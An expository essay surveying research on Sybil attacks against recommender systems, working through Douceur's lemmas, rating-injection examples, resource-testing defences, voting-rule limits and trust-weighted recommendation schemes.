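# Fake accounts and recommender systems: what Douceur's Sybil-attack result rules out and what it leaves possible

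## How a recommender uses ratings, and what a fake account changes

A recommender system is software that picks out the few films, products or news stories a particular person is likely to want when there are too many to look through. Many large services, including Amazon, YouTube and Netflix, have built theirs on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the ratings or behaviour of other users. The method works only if a great many people contribute, so services let almost anyone open an account at little or no cost. One person or organisation can therefore open many accounts and rate items as if they were many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. An account is fake, in this sense, when its owner already has another and uses this one to pose as someone else. John Douceur proved in 2002 that a distributed system cannot in practice prevent such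 attacks without a trusted authority that ties identities to real people or organisations. His result does not settle how much damage fake accounts can do to a recommender, which can work without identifying its users.

### Predicting one missing rating

Automated collaborative filtering dates from the early 1990s. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system for Usenet, a worldwide network of bulletin boards, whose readers rated articles from 1 to 5. The software compared each reader's past ratings with everyone else's and predicted ratings for articles the reader had not yet opened, assuming that people who agreed before will probably agree again. Resnick and colleagues described this as filling in the missing ratings in a table of people and articles. Readers could use pseudonyms, and a pseudonymous rating was as useful as a signed one, because the calculation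 depended only on which ratings came from the same account.

Su and Khoshgoftaar (2009), in *A Survey of Collaborative Filtering Techniques*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The table contains five users' ratings of four items, with some ratings missing, and the task is to predict user 1's rating of item 2. The last column shows how much weight each other user has in predictions for user 1.

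| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Weight for user 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4 | ? | 5 | 5 | |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | −1 |
| User 3 | 3 | – | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| User 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – | 0 |
| User 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.756 |

The weight is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two users' ratings rise and fall together on the items both have rated. Users 1 and 5 both rated items 1, 3 and 4. User 1's ratings of these items (4, 5, 5) differ from their average of 4.67 by −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. User 5's (2, 3, 5) differ from their average of 3.33 by −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives 1.33. To get the correlation, we square each user's differences, add them up, take the square root of each sum, and multiply the two roots to get 1.76. Dividing 1.33 by 1.76 gives 0.756. User 2 preferred item 1 to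 item 3, the reverse of user 1's order, so user 2 gets −1. User 4 has only one item in common with user 1, which is too few to calculate a correlation, so user 4 gets 0.

The predicted rating is user 1's average rating plus a weighted average of how far each rating of item 2 is above or below that rater's average.

User 2's rating of 2 is 0.5 below that user's average for the other items, and multiplying by the weight of −1 gives +0.5. User 4's rating equals that user's average, so it adds nothing. User 5's rating of 1 is 2.33 below average, and multiplying by the weight of 0.756 gives −1.76. The three contributions sum to −1.26. Dividing by 1.756, the sum of the weights' absolute values, gives −0.72, so the prediction is 4.67 − 0.72, or 3.95.

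User 3 never rated item 2, so they don't affect the prediction. User 5 has fairly similar taste to user 1 and disliked the item, which lowers the prediction. User 2 also disliked it but has the opposite taste to user 1, so that dislike raises the prediction slightly.

Other recommenders calculate differently from the same kind of table. Fang, Gong and colleagues describe three of them in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018). One looks for items that often occur together in people's histories. Another approximates the whole table with a few hidden factors. A third takes a random walk through the network of users and items and recommends the items where the walk lands most often. Many services use purchases and clicks instead of explicit ratings. In each case an account supplies a row of data, and whoever fills in that row has some influence on the recommendations.

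### Adding two fake accounts

Suppose the seller of item 2 opens two accounts, copies user 1's ratings of items 1, 3 and 4 into both, and gives item 2 a 5. Each account has a correlation of 1 with user 1, higher than any genuine user's, and the prediction rises from 3.95 to 4.51. The formula measures every rating against the rater's own average, so a 5 counts for more from an account that rates everything else low. If both accounts instead rate those items 1, 2 and 2, they follow the same pattern as user 1's 4, 5 and 5, so the correlation stays at 1. Two such accounts raise the prediction to 6.11 and one alone raises it to 5.42, both above the top of the scale. A rival who copies user 1's ratings into two accounts and gives item 2 a 1 lowers the prediction to 2.38.

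Two new accounts would move a prediction much less on a real service than in a table of five people. Their influence would still depend on whom they resemble. In the example, the seller's accounts have a correlation of exactly 0 with user 3, who has not rated item 2 either, so they do not change that user's prediction. A party that wants to reach many users therefore needs profiles that resemble many users. Resemblance is easy to produce when data are sparse. If two accounts have only two rated items in common, their correlation is always 1 or −1 (unless one of them gave both items the same rating), which is why user 2 got such an extreme weight. Su and Khoshgoftaar mention one remedy, which is to shrink the weight of users with fewer than 50 items in common. This forces an attacker to enter more ratings per account.

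*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives a similar example in which the recommender adopts the opinion of the most similar user. Seven genuine users have rated books on a scale from 0 to 1. The one whose ratings are closest to those of a reader named Alice gave one book 0.0, so the system predicts that Alice would strongly dislike it. The book's author, Eve, then adds five profiles copied from existing ones, each with a top rating for her book. The copy of Alice's own profile becomes her nearest neighbour, and the prediction changes to 1.0. Using the three nearest neighbours would not prevent this, because two of them are Eve's profiles. Burke and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for Eve to know everyone's ratings, but an attacker can often learn each item's average rating from the site itself.

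Resnick and colleagues expected readers to rate honestly because dishonest ratings would spoil the predictions those readers received. Someone who opens an account only to promote a book doesn't need the account's recommendations, so they lose nothing by lying.

In an injection attack, also called shilling or data poisoning, someone adds fake users with chosen ratings to the data a recommender learns from. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses "poisoning" more broadly to include interference with the training process. A seller might want to promote an item so that the system recommends it to more people, while a competitor might want to demote it. Fang and colleagues treat demotion as a special case of promotion, since an attacker can promote other items until they displace the target from people's lists. *Spattack* (2025) distinguishes both from attacks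 that degrade recommendations generally, and rates attacks on a chosen item as typically more harmful because they may go unnoticed. That seems right, since an operator who watches overall accuracy might notice a general decline, but one book can get into thousands of lists without changing that accuracy much. Burke and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened.

### Why a few accounts can outvote everyone else

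The number of fake accounts an attacker needs depends on how many honest people rate the item, usually a tiny fraction of those who use the service. *DSybil*, a paper by Yu, Shi and colleagues on a recommender they designed to withstand Sybil attacks, puts the share of honest users who vote on a given item at roughly 1% or 0.1%. On a service with a million honest users, that is 10,000 or 1,000 people. An attacker with 10,001 or 1,001 accounts would then have a majority on the item while controlling less than 1% of all accounts.

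Some other systems can tolerate a much larger share of fake participants. Yu and colleagues compare recommenders with distributed hash tables, which spread stored data over many computers and which engineers can secure as long as fewer than a quarter of the participants are fake. Unlike the honest computers in such a network, which always participate, an honest user of a recommender has rated almost none of the items.

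Readers can check the percentages against public datasets. The Netflix figures below come from *Dissecting the Netflix Dataset* (2006), which describes the data Netflix released for a prize competition. The figures for the news site Digg come from a year of votes collected by Yu and colleagues. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, publishes ratings from its film site MovieLens, and McAuley Lab, at the University of California, San Diego, has gathered Amazon reviews. The last two columns are calculated by division.

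| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings or votes | Average per item | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 1998–2005 | 480,189 | 17,770 | 100.5 million | 5,655 | 1.2% |
| Digg, 2007–2008 | 496,622 | 36,103 | 44.7 million | 1,239 | 0.25% |
| MovieLens, 1995–2023 | 200,948 | 87,585 | 32.0 million | 365 | 0.18% |
| Amazon, 1996–2023 | 54.5 million | 48.2 million | 571.5 million | 12 | 0.00002% |

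So the estimate is about right for films and news stories but far too high for a large shop, where 13 accounts would outnumber the reviewers of an average product. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, go further and treat 1% as a ceiling that even very popular items do not exceed, but the average film in the Netflix data exceeds it. Averages also overstate how many ratings a typical item gets, because a few hits collect a large part of them. And the MovieLens sample contains only people who had rated at least 20 films, so the share of all account holders who rated a given film must be lower than in the sample.

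Having more honest users gives a service only limited protection against fake accounts. Yu and colleagues cite evidence of botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one party's control, with 100,000 machines. Even if a defence limited the attacker to one account per machine, the service would need between 10 million and 100 million honest users for the genuine voters on an item to match the fake accounts in number.

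All this assumes that every account counts equally. Collaborative filtering weights accounts, as in the table of five users, and the weighting can make a well-chosen fake profile count for more than a genuine one, or make a thousand fake profiles count for almost nothing. Attackers have learned to exploit it. *IndirectAD* (2025), for instance, promotes an item through a second "trigger" item and needs fewer fake profiles than attacks that promote the item directly.

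### Telling fakes apart, limiting their number, limiting their harm

Proposals for dealing with fake accounts have three aims: to identify and delete the fakes, to limit how many accounts any one party opens, or to tolerate the fakes and limit the harm they do. Success at one aim is easy to mistake for success at another. For a recommender, the natural measure of harm is what Yu and colleagues call loss, the number of bad items that a target user (the honest user receiving the recommendations) consumes because the system recommended them.

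Fake accounts are hard to tell from real ones partly because a recommender is meant to let strangers change what it does. On most other systems, as Burke and colleagues observe, a stranger who could do that would count as an intruder. Some honest people also have odd tastes that match no group, so an unusual profile is weak evidence that an account is fake. When Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to spot fake users by their ratings, it missed between 20% and 50% of them. An operator may even be able to see that something has biased an item's ratings without being able to say which accounts did it.

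A service can limit the number of accounts without identifying the fakes. Mohaisen and Kim sort the methods into certification by a trusted authority, tests of resources such as computing power or internet addresses, and the use of social networks. Charging a fee for each account would also limit the number. But a recommender can tolerate few fakes. If a service kept out 99% of an attacker's 100,000 accounts, the remaining 1,000 would still outnumber the honest raters of an average MovieLens film by nearly three to one.

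Yu and colleagues conclude that capping the share of fake accounts is unlikely to protect a recommender, so they try to limit the harm the accounts can do. If Bob votes for stories that Alice then finds bad, the system can reduce Bob's influence on what Alice sees, whoever Bob is. Even a million accounts do no harm if they have no influence. This approach also covers bribed users and stolen accounts, which are not strictly fake but which Yu and colleagues count among the attacker's identities. Certifying that every account belongs to a different person would not protect against bribed users.

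Douceur's theorem is about telling identities apart and limiting their number. It leaves open whether a recommender can keep loss small when its operator can do neither.

Evidence about fake-account attacks on recommenders comes from proofs, experiments, market measurements and platform records, each with different limits. A proof covers every attack its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has thought of, but those assumptions may not fit a real service. For example, some of the earlier guarantees that Yu and colleagues review require every user to vote in every round. Experiments that inject fake users into recorded ratings show what a particular attack does to a particular algorithm. They can establish that the algorithm is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because a defence that holds against the attacks its designers tried may fail against a cleverer one. Market measurements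 show what an attacker has to spend on accounts, but not how much that spending changes recommendations. Platform records come closest to showing real attacks on real users, but they cover only the fake accounts that somebody caught.

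## What Douceur proved

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files or run calculations for one another and no company is in charge. Someone who distrusts any single stranger's machine can store the same file on five of them and still have it if four fail. But if one party controls all five, it can destroy every copy. Douceur asked whether a computer can establish over a network that two apparent strangers are different parties, and concluded that this is practically impossible in a large system without a trusted authority.

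Douceur based this conclusion on four lemmas, whose proofs he describes as nearly trivial, and on a judgement about what large systems can achieve in practice. The lemmas hold in any system that fits his model. The judgement is plausible but not a mathematical result, and later researchers have had some success in working around it.

### The model

Douceur's model consists of parties, which he calls entities, and a network that connects them. Correct parties follow the rules set by the system's designer, while faulty parties can do anything their resources allow. Parties broadcast their messages, which reach all the others within a fixed time, though not necessarily in the same order.

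Parties know one another only through identities. An identity can be as simple as a short fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Whoever holds the matching secret key can prove that different messages came from the same sender, and nobody else can pose as that sender. The model also limits computing power, so that every party can encrypt and sign messages but none can do the far greater computation needed to break a key. Identities are therefore persistent and unforgeable. It remains unknown how many of them belong to one party, because generating a new key takes almost no effort. The lemmas concern one correct party, the verifier, which has to decide which identities to accept.

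Douceur's model leaves out lost messages and attacks that flood a network with traffic to cut people off, both of which happen on real networks. Leaving them out doesn't weaken his proof that defences fail, because an attacker who wins when every message arrives on time will also win under worse conditions. It would weaken a proof that a defence works, since the defence might fail on a real network. Douceur did deny defenders a direct physical link to another machine, on the grounds that a wire to a known machine already amounts to identification.

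### Testing identities directly

Without an authority, a verifier can test identities itself or rely on others to vouch for them. In a direct test, two strangers can prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, so the test has to use up some limited resource. Douceur describes tests of communication, storage and computation.

To test communication, the verifier broadcasts a request for identities and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time. To test storage, it sends each identity a large file of incompressible random data, keeps a few excerpts, and later asks for them back. To test computation, it picks a random number y and asks the identity to find x and z such that hashing the string x, y, z gives a result ending in n binary zeros. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length, and the identity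 can find a solution only by trial and error. This takes about a million attempts on average when n = 20, and each further zero doubles the work. The verifier can check a solution by computing one hash.

Lemma 1 shows that if one party has ρ times the resources of the weakest party the system must admit, it can present ρ identities, rounded down. Suppose the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop to solve in a minute. A party with 1,000 times the laptop's computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 1,000 identities. The proof is that if 1,000 laptops could pass, so can anyone with the resources of 1,000 laptops. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because it excludes the laptop before it hinders the attacker. A well-run test does limit this attacker to 1,000 identities, but the limit rises with the attacker's resources.

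Even that limit disappears if the verifier tests newcomers as they arrive. According to Lemma 2, a single faulty party can then present any number of identities, because the resources it used for one test are free again for the next. At a minute per puzzle, the old laptop could add 1,440 identities a day, or more than half a million a year. To prevent this, the verifier has to test all identities at the same time, including those it accepted long ago.

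Storage is a partial exception. A verifier can keep asking for new excerpts of the data it sent out and drop any identity that fails to produce them, so it eventually catches an attacker who passed the first test. This requires honest parties to keep most of their storage tied up for as long as they belong to the system. Douceur suggests that the data could be worth storing for its own sake, encrypted with a different key for each party so that no two files are alike.

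### Letting identities vouch for one another

One verifier can hardly test everyone in a large network at once, so it might share the work. It could accept anyone vouched for by ten identities it has already accepted, much as users of the encryption program PGP sign one another's keys.

Lemma 3 shows that if such a rule requires ten vouchers, ten colluding parties can each pass the test once, legitimately, and then vouch for as many invented identities as they like. A single party with ten times the minimum resources can do the same alone, since by Lemma 1 it can pass ten tests. For a group of f parties facing a requirement of q vouchers, combined resources of q + f times the minimum are always enough. The extra f allows for rounding. For example, two parties with 5.5 and 4.9 times the minimum have 10.4 between them but can pass only 5 + 4 = 9 tests.

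The verifier could ask for more vouchers, but it would need more of them than there are faulty parties in the whole system. If one party in a thousand is faulty, a network of 10,000 has ten faulty parties and a network of ten million has 10,000.

A single attacker with ordinary resources can carry out the attack in Lemma 4. Suppose 10,000 correct parties test newcomers at times of their own choosing, and a verifier accepts any identity that ten of them vouch for. The attacker divides the 10,000 into 1,000 groups of ten and goes from group to group, passing each group's tests under a different identity. Each of the 1,000 identities ends up with ten honest vouchers, so the verifier accepts them all. At a minute per group, this takes less than 17 hours. No correct party has directly tested more than one of the attacker's identities, so none has seen anything suspicious. To hold the attacker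 to one identity by raising the requirement alone, the verifier would have to ask for more than 5,000 vouchers.

The alternative is for all the correct parties to test at the same time, so an honest newcomer faces thousands of tests at once. One broadcast reply can answer any number of communication tests, at least in the model. Storage tests probably can't be combined, because space that holds one verifier's data can't hold another's. Douceur found a way to combine computation tests. The newcomer strings all the puzzle numbers together, adds a number w at the end, and varies w until the hash of the whole string ends in enough zeros. Each verifier finds its own y in the string, and the rest serves as x and z. An attacker might use the same method to solve the puzzles of several fake identities at once, but the verifier would notice that they had all submitted the same string.

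Douceur estimates that when testers don't coordinate and each faulty party can present g identities, a system that can tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of faulty parties. For example, if a system can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty and g is 1,000, it can tolerate only one faulty party in 3,000. He concedes that this may be acceptable for some systems.

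### Why Douceur thought the conditions unrealistic

Douceur concludes that parties could tell one another apart without an authority if three conditions held:

- All parties have nearly the same resources.
- All parties test all identities at the same time, across the whole system.
- Anyone who gets in on the word of others needs more vouchers than there are faulty parties in the system.

He claims that in a large distributed system nobody could justify assuming these conditions or enforce them. His claim seems strongest for equal resources, since the same network may contain old phones and data centres. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Laurie and Clayton about email. Making senders solve puzzles would not stop spam, because puzzles hard enough to deter spammers with thousands of hijacked computers would also burden legitimate senders.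 Simultaneous testing is an engineering problem by comparison, and some later systems test all their members together at intervals.

Bazzi and Konjevod point out in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks* that a defender may only need to know that a group of identities contains many different parties, not which identities are distinct. Their method uses the machines' locations, which Douceur's model leaves out. Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are 1,000 km apart, and the only attacker is within 500 km of A. The attacker can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't reply faster than a signal can travel, so none of its identities can appear to be within 500 km of B. If someone stores a file with ten identities that have proved they are within 500 km of A and ten that have proved they are within 500 km of B, at least ten different parties hold the file,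 though the person storing it doesn't know which ten.

This does not contradict the lemmas, because it uses information that they exclude. It would have limited use for a recommender, since a party with machines in many cities could appear in all of them.

### Certification that nobody calls certification

Some systems depend on an authority without appearing to, which Douceur calls implicit certification. The file-storage system CFS, for example, identified each machine partly by its internet address. An attacker could not invent addresses at will, because they ultimately come from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. Another system used cryptographic keys embedded in the hardware by its manufacturer. Such arrangements may well prevent Sybil attacks, but only as long as the outside body keeps identities scarce.

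That body has no duty to the systems that rely on it. Douceur's example is the privacy extensions to IPv6, the newer internet addressing scheme, which undid much of the central allocation that CFS assumed. Bazzi and Konjevod add that attackers can forge addresses and that internet providers often change a customer's address.

One scarce resource may also support several identities. Maleki and colleagues studied Tor, an anonymity network of volunteer-run relays. Tor limits the number of relays at each address, and in 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. In their model, the change made it 8% to 72% cheaper to gain control of a quarter of the directories that help users find hidden services, depending on how expensive addresses are relative to relays. They found the same problem with phone verification, where one number can verify several accounts. Estimates that assume one number per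 account overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A platform that asks for a phone number is using telephone companies as certifiers, and it may not have checked the terms on which they issue numbers.

### Making attackers keep paying

If an operator can't prevent fake identities, it can still try to make them expensive. *Quantifying Resistance to the Sybil Attack* (Margolin and Levine, 2008) treats the attack as an investment that pays off only if the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of an identity, exceeds a critical value that depends on the application. Margolin and Levine propose a recurring fee because a one-time charge becomes trivial over time, as when a $1 sign-up fee works out to a cent a week for an account that lasts 100 weeks.

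Requiring identities to commit resources repeatedly is not enough if an attacker can reuse those resources. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total resources needed to hold influence need not grow in proportion to how long it is held, provided that influence adds up across identities and the resource is divisible, reusable and transferable between them. Computer hardware, storage and money are all resources of this kind. An attacker who buys 1,000 processors for one round of puzzles can use them again in the next.

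In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so extra processors cannot speed it up. At the start of each period, a public source issues a fresh random value. Every identity combines the value with its own key, runs the calculation on the result and submits the answer before a common deadline. Nobody can do the work in advance or use one answer for two identities. The common deadline applies Douceur's requirement that identities be tested simultaneously.

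The choice of task matters a great deal because it determines how much an attacker gains from better hardware. On hash puzzles, a graphics card does the work of about 3,500 ordinary processor cores and a specialised mining chip that of 65 million. On the sequential calculation, the fastest known processor is only two to eight times as fast as an ordinary one, and Maleki and colleagues assume a factor of 28 for a purpose-built chip that does not yet exist. They calculated the attacker's share of active identities in a system with 10,000 honest participants:

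| Task in each period | Attacker's hardware | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a message | 1 core | 89% |
| Hash puzzle | 1 graphics card | 26% |
| Hash puzzle | 10 graphics cards | 78% |
| Sequential calculation | 1 core | 0.07% |
| Sequential calculation | 100 cores | 6.5% |
| Sequential calculation | 1,000 cores | 41% |

The sequential task reduces the advantage of each processor but cannot limit how many processors a party has, so Lemma 1 still applies. The 100 cores in the table keep 700 identities active, nearly twice the number of people who rated the average MovieLens film. Renting 100 cores costs about $1.60 an hour at the lowest cloud price that Maleki and colleagues found. In a recommender, a rating normally stays in the data after the account that gave it becomes inactive, so an attacker could keep the accounts active for one period, rate, and leave. To prevent this, the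 operator would have to discard the ratings of inactive accounts, including those of honest people who have lost interest.

Honest users must also spend these resources, whether or not anyone is attacking. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) presented the first defence in which the ratio of honest parties' spending to the attacker's shrinks towards zero as the attack grows. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) extended the idea to systems whose membership changes quickly. Its algorithm, Ergo, gives each newcomer a puzzle whose difficulty is one plus the number of identities that joined recently, meaning within about the time it normally takes one honest newcomer to arrive. When arrivals and departures add up to one eleventh of the membership, every member has to solve an easy puzzle at the same moment, and the server removes those who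 fail.

Suppose one honest party joins each second and the attacker adds 99 fakes. The difficulty of entry rises to about 100, so the attacker spends roughly 99 × 100, or about 10,000 units a second, while the honest newcomer spends 100. Existing members spend a fixed multiple of the 100 arrivals on the mass tests. Total honest spending is therefore on the order of 100, the square root of what the attacker spends. If the attacker quadruples its spending, honest spending only doubles. In general, if the attacker spends T per second and J honest parties join per second, honest spending is on the order of √(TJ) + J.

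*Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) proves that no defence built on periodic mass tests can improve on this by more than a constant factor. It also relies on a procedure that lets honest parties agree on an initial list of identities in which the share of fakes is no larger than the attacker's share of computing power. Douceur considered such system-wide coordination unrealistic. These algorithms achieve it by assuming that messages arrive promptly and that the attacker has few resources compared with everyone else.

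Ergo guarantees that fakes always make up less than a sixth of all identities if the attacker controls no more than an eighteenth of the resources. That limit is low enough for protocols in which every honest computer votes, but on a recommender with a million honest users it would allow almost 200,000 fakes. If ratings were as sparse as on MovieLens, the fakes could outnumber an average item's honest raters by more than 100 to one.

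### How far the result reaches a recommender

Douceur assumed there was no central authority that could vouch that each identity belongs to a different party. The operator of a recommender usually issues every account name, stores every rating and can close any account, but it can't vouch for this if it opens an account for anyone with an email address. When a stranger registers, the operator is in the same position as Douceur's verifier, so his lemmas about unequal resources and staggered tests apply unchanged.

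A central operator that does all the testing itself has no other testers to coordinate and does not need to trust users to vouch for one another, although some platforms choose to use such evidence, for instance by looking at who is friends with whom. It can also test all its users at once, perhaps with a weekly puzzle like the one Yu and colleagues consider for DSybil. But central testing does not make users' resources equal. Gupta and colleagues describe Ergo as running on a single server, and they still have to assume a limit on the attacker's resources.

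Knowing how many people use the service would not be enough either. In *Permissionless Consensus*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) study a task where each participant starts with a 0 or a 1 and all the honest ones must settle on the same answer. If everyone starts with the same value, that must be the answer. They prove that no procedure can guarantee this when faulty parties can use unlimited identities for free. This holds however small the proportion of faulty parties, even if the full list of participants is known and every message arrives on time. In the proof, one faulty party invents as many identities as there are honest participants and makes them all act like honest participants who started with the opposite value. An honest participant then sees two equal groups, one for 0 and one for 1, and cannot tell which is fake. The impossibility disappears if every party has exactly one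 identity.

Readers often see Douceur's result stated more strongly than he stated it. In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin sorted 90 papers by how they dealt with the attack. They credit Douceur with proving that trusted certification is "the only approach that has the potential to completely eliminate ...". His lemmas don't quite show that, since he allows that resource tests could work under his three conditions, though he rejects them as impractical. Certification also has only the "potential" to eliminate the attacks because, as Levine and colleagues note, Douceur offers no method for making sure that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost and stolen identities.

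A defense that doesn't completely eliminate fake identities can still be useful, because how much the remaining fakes matter depends on the application. Levine and colleagues note that two identities are enough for an attack on anonymity in Tor. By contrast, even a thousand fake identities can't pass off a wrong factorization of a large number, because anyone can multiply the factors and check.

In Douceur's own example, harm follows directly from the lack of distinct parties, because five copies of a file on one party's machines give no more protection against that party than one copy. With ratings, a lack of distinct parties need not cause harm. Someone who keeps separate accounts for work and home and rates honestly from both has broken the rule of one identity per party, yet both sets of ratings may help other people. Bribed users, by contrast, are distinct people whose ratings do harm.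 The lemmas don't measure whether a rating is useful, so they set no lower or upper bound on a recommender's loss.

A recommender's user also has information that the participants in Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's proof lack. Once Alice has watched a film, she knows whether she liked it, and no number of fake accounts can change that. But she has to watch a film to check it, so she may spend an evening on a bad one.

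## Limits on any rule for combining ratings

Until Alice has watched a film, she has only other people's ratings to go on, and the recommender needs a rule for combining them. The simplest are equal-weight rules, whose result does not depend on which account gave which rating. Averages, medians and majority votes are all equal-weight rules, and they all fail once an attacker has enough accounts. Rules that treat accounts differently can do better, but they have to ignore some honest ratings.

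### Averages, medians and votes

Suppose 1,000 honest users rate a film. Of these, 250 give it a 3, 500 give it a 4 and 250 give it a 5, so the average is 4.0. An attacker then adds ratings of 1.

| Fake ratings of 1 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 499 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 999 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1,001 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 9,000 | 1.3 | 1 |

A single fake low rating lowers the mean, but the median stays within the range of honest ratings as long as the fakes are a minority. If there are 1,000 honest ratings, an attacker with 1,001 fake accounts can set the median to any rating.

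A different equal-weight rule would not help, because the result of any such rule depends only on how many ratings there are of each value. The 9,000 fakes have the same effect as 9,000 honest people who hated the film, so a rule that ignored the fakes would have to ignore those people too.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out what voting rules can still achieve if they must treat all options alike and never reward anyone for not voting or for casting extra votes. He considered rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings of the options, possibly with some randomness.

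With two options, the most responsive rule of this kind picks an option that every voter supports and otherwise flips a coin. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) points out that it flips the coin even when the vote is 100 to 1. With one vote for A and one for B, each option must have an even chance because the rule treats them alike. If 99 more votes for A raised A's chance, A's only supporter would have a reason to cast them all from fake accounts. If they lowered it, some of the 99 voters would do better by not voting. The extra votes must therefore leave A's chance at one half.

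Conitzer's theorem covers any number of options. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one every voter prefers, or flips a coin if the voters disagree. If the options are films X, Y and Z and every voter ranks X first, X still wins at most two times in three, because one in three of the pairs the rule draws is Y and Z.

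This assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer assume instead that each one costs c, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. With two options, the leading option then wins under the best rule with probability ½ plus c times its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, a vote of 3 to 2 gives the leading option a 65% chance, and a lead of four votes makes it certain to win. In a large electorate the lead is rarely smaller than that, so the rule nearly always picks the majority's choice.

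How well this works depends on c, which may be tiny for a commercial attacker. Someone who pays 10 cents for an account and expects to earn $1,000 from a recommendation has a c of 0.0001. To deter that person, the rule can give an option with a 1,000-vote lead at most a 60% chance of winning, and the option needs a lead of 5,000 to be sure of winning.

People who want the same result can also share the cost of extra votes. With c at 0.15 and a tie of 2 to 2, A's two supporters can each cast one extra vote and raise A's chance from 50% to 80%. Each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that removes this incentive, but its result barely responds to the votes. If c is 0.01 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, the rule goes against the majority at least 49% of the time in very large electorates.

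### Weighting accounts by reputation

A service might instead give more weight to accounts that other accounts trust. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes three threats to such a system: people can start over after earning a bad reputation, give careless or dishonest feedback, or use fake accounts to invent feedback about themselves.

A reputation system takes a network of accounts that trust one another to various degrees and ranks them. It is symmetric if the ranking depends only on the pattern of links, so that swapping two accounts' names just swaps their places. PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, is symmetric. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric system can stop people from improving their rank with fake accounts, unless it ranks everyone equally.

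A user can cheat a symmetric system by copying the whole network. Suppose Carol ranks above Mallory in a network of 50 traders. Mallory creates 50 fakes and has them trust one another exactly as the 50 real traders do. The two networks are now identical, so a symmetric system must give Carol and her double the same rank. Mallory controls the double, so she can now trade under an account that ranks as high as Carol's. Loiseau (2016) includes a stronger version of the theorem in the lecture course *Network Economics*, which shows that no symmetric system is safe even if each person can add only one fake.

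Some asymmetric systems avoid the theorem's limit by measuring trust from a particular starting account. One method treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and scores an account by how much could flow to it from the starting account. Mallory's copied network would score zero because no pipe leads to it. If she connects the fakes to her own account, any trust that reaches them must pass through the links other people gave her, so no fake can score higher than she did before. She may still rise in the ranking by lowering other people's scores. Loiseau lists a second method, PathRank, which uses the shortest chain of trust from the starting account and also prevents her from rising this way.

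A recommender can use the target user as the starting account. It then needs to know whom that user trusts.

### Recommendations through friends

If a service has a social network, it could show Alice the median of her friends' ratings for a film. Fake accounts would have no effect unless she befriended them, but for most films, few or none of her friends will have given a rating. In *False-Name-Proof Recommendations in Social Networks*, Brill, Conitzer and colleagues asked how far beyond a user's friends a recommender can gather ratings without becoming vulnerable to fake accounts.

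In Brill and colleagues' approach, the recommender first gives each rater a weight that depends on the friendship network and on who has rated the film, but not on the ratings themselves. It then combines the ratings using those weights. Their "no harm" axiom requires that nobody can reduce another person's weight by creating fake accounts.

This is enough to make a weighted median safe. Suppose the median is 3 and Mallory wants it higher. People who rated the film 3 or lower have at least half the total weight, and her fakes can't take any of it from them, so the median can't rise above 3. When ratings are either "like" or "dislike", Brill and colleagues show that a weighted average is safe if and only if the weights satisfy the axiom.

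The axiom also forces the recommender to ignore some honest people. Suppose Bob and Dan have both rated a film, and Dan is connected to Alice only through Bob. Suppose also that Dan's rating has a weight of 1%. Bob could create 100 more accounts in the same position as Dan's. Accounts in the same position must get the same weight, and Dan's can't fall, so the 101 accounts would need 101% of the total. Dan's weight must therefore be zero, even if he is a real person.

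Brill and colleagues designed a method, LEGIT+, that ignores no more raters than the axiom requires. Suppose Alice has two friends, Bob and Carol. Bob has rated a film and Carol has not. Dan and Frank have also rated it, but they are connected to Alice only through Carol. Bob gets half the weight, and Dan and Frank get a quarter each. If Dan and Frank are Carol's fakes, she gains nothing from them, because she could have had the same half of the weight by rating the film herself. If an account would stay connected to Alice after the recommender removed any one other account, it can't be one person's fake, so it gets its own share.

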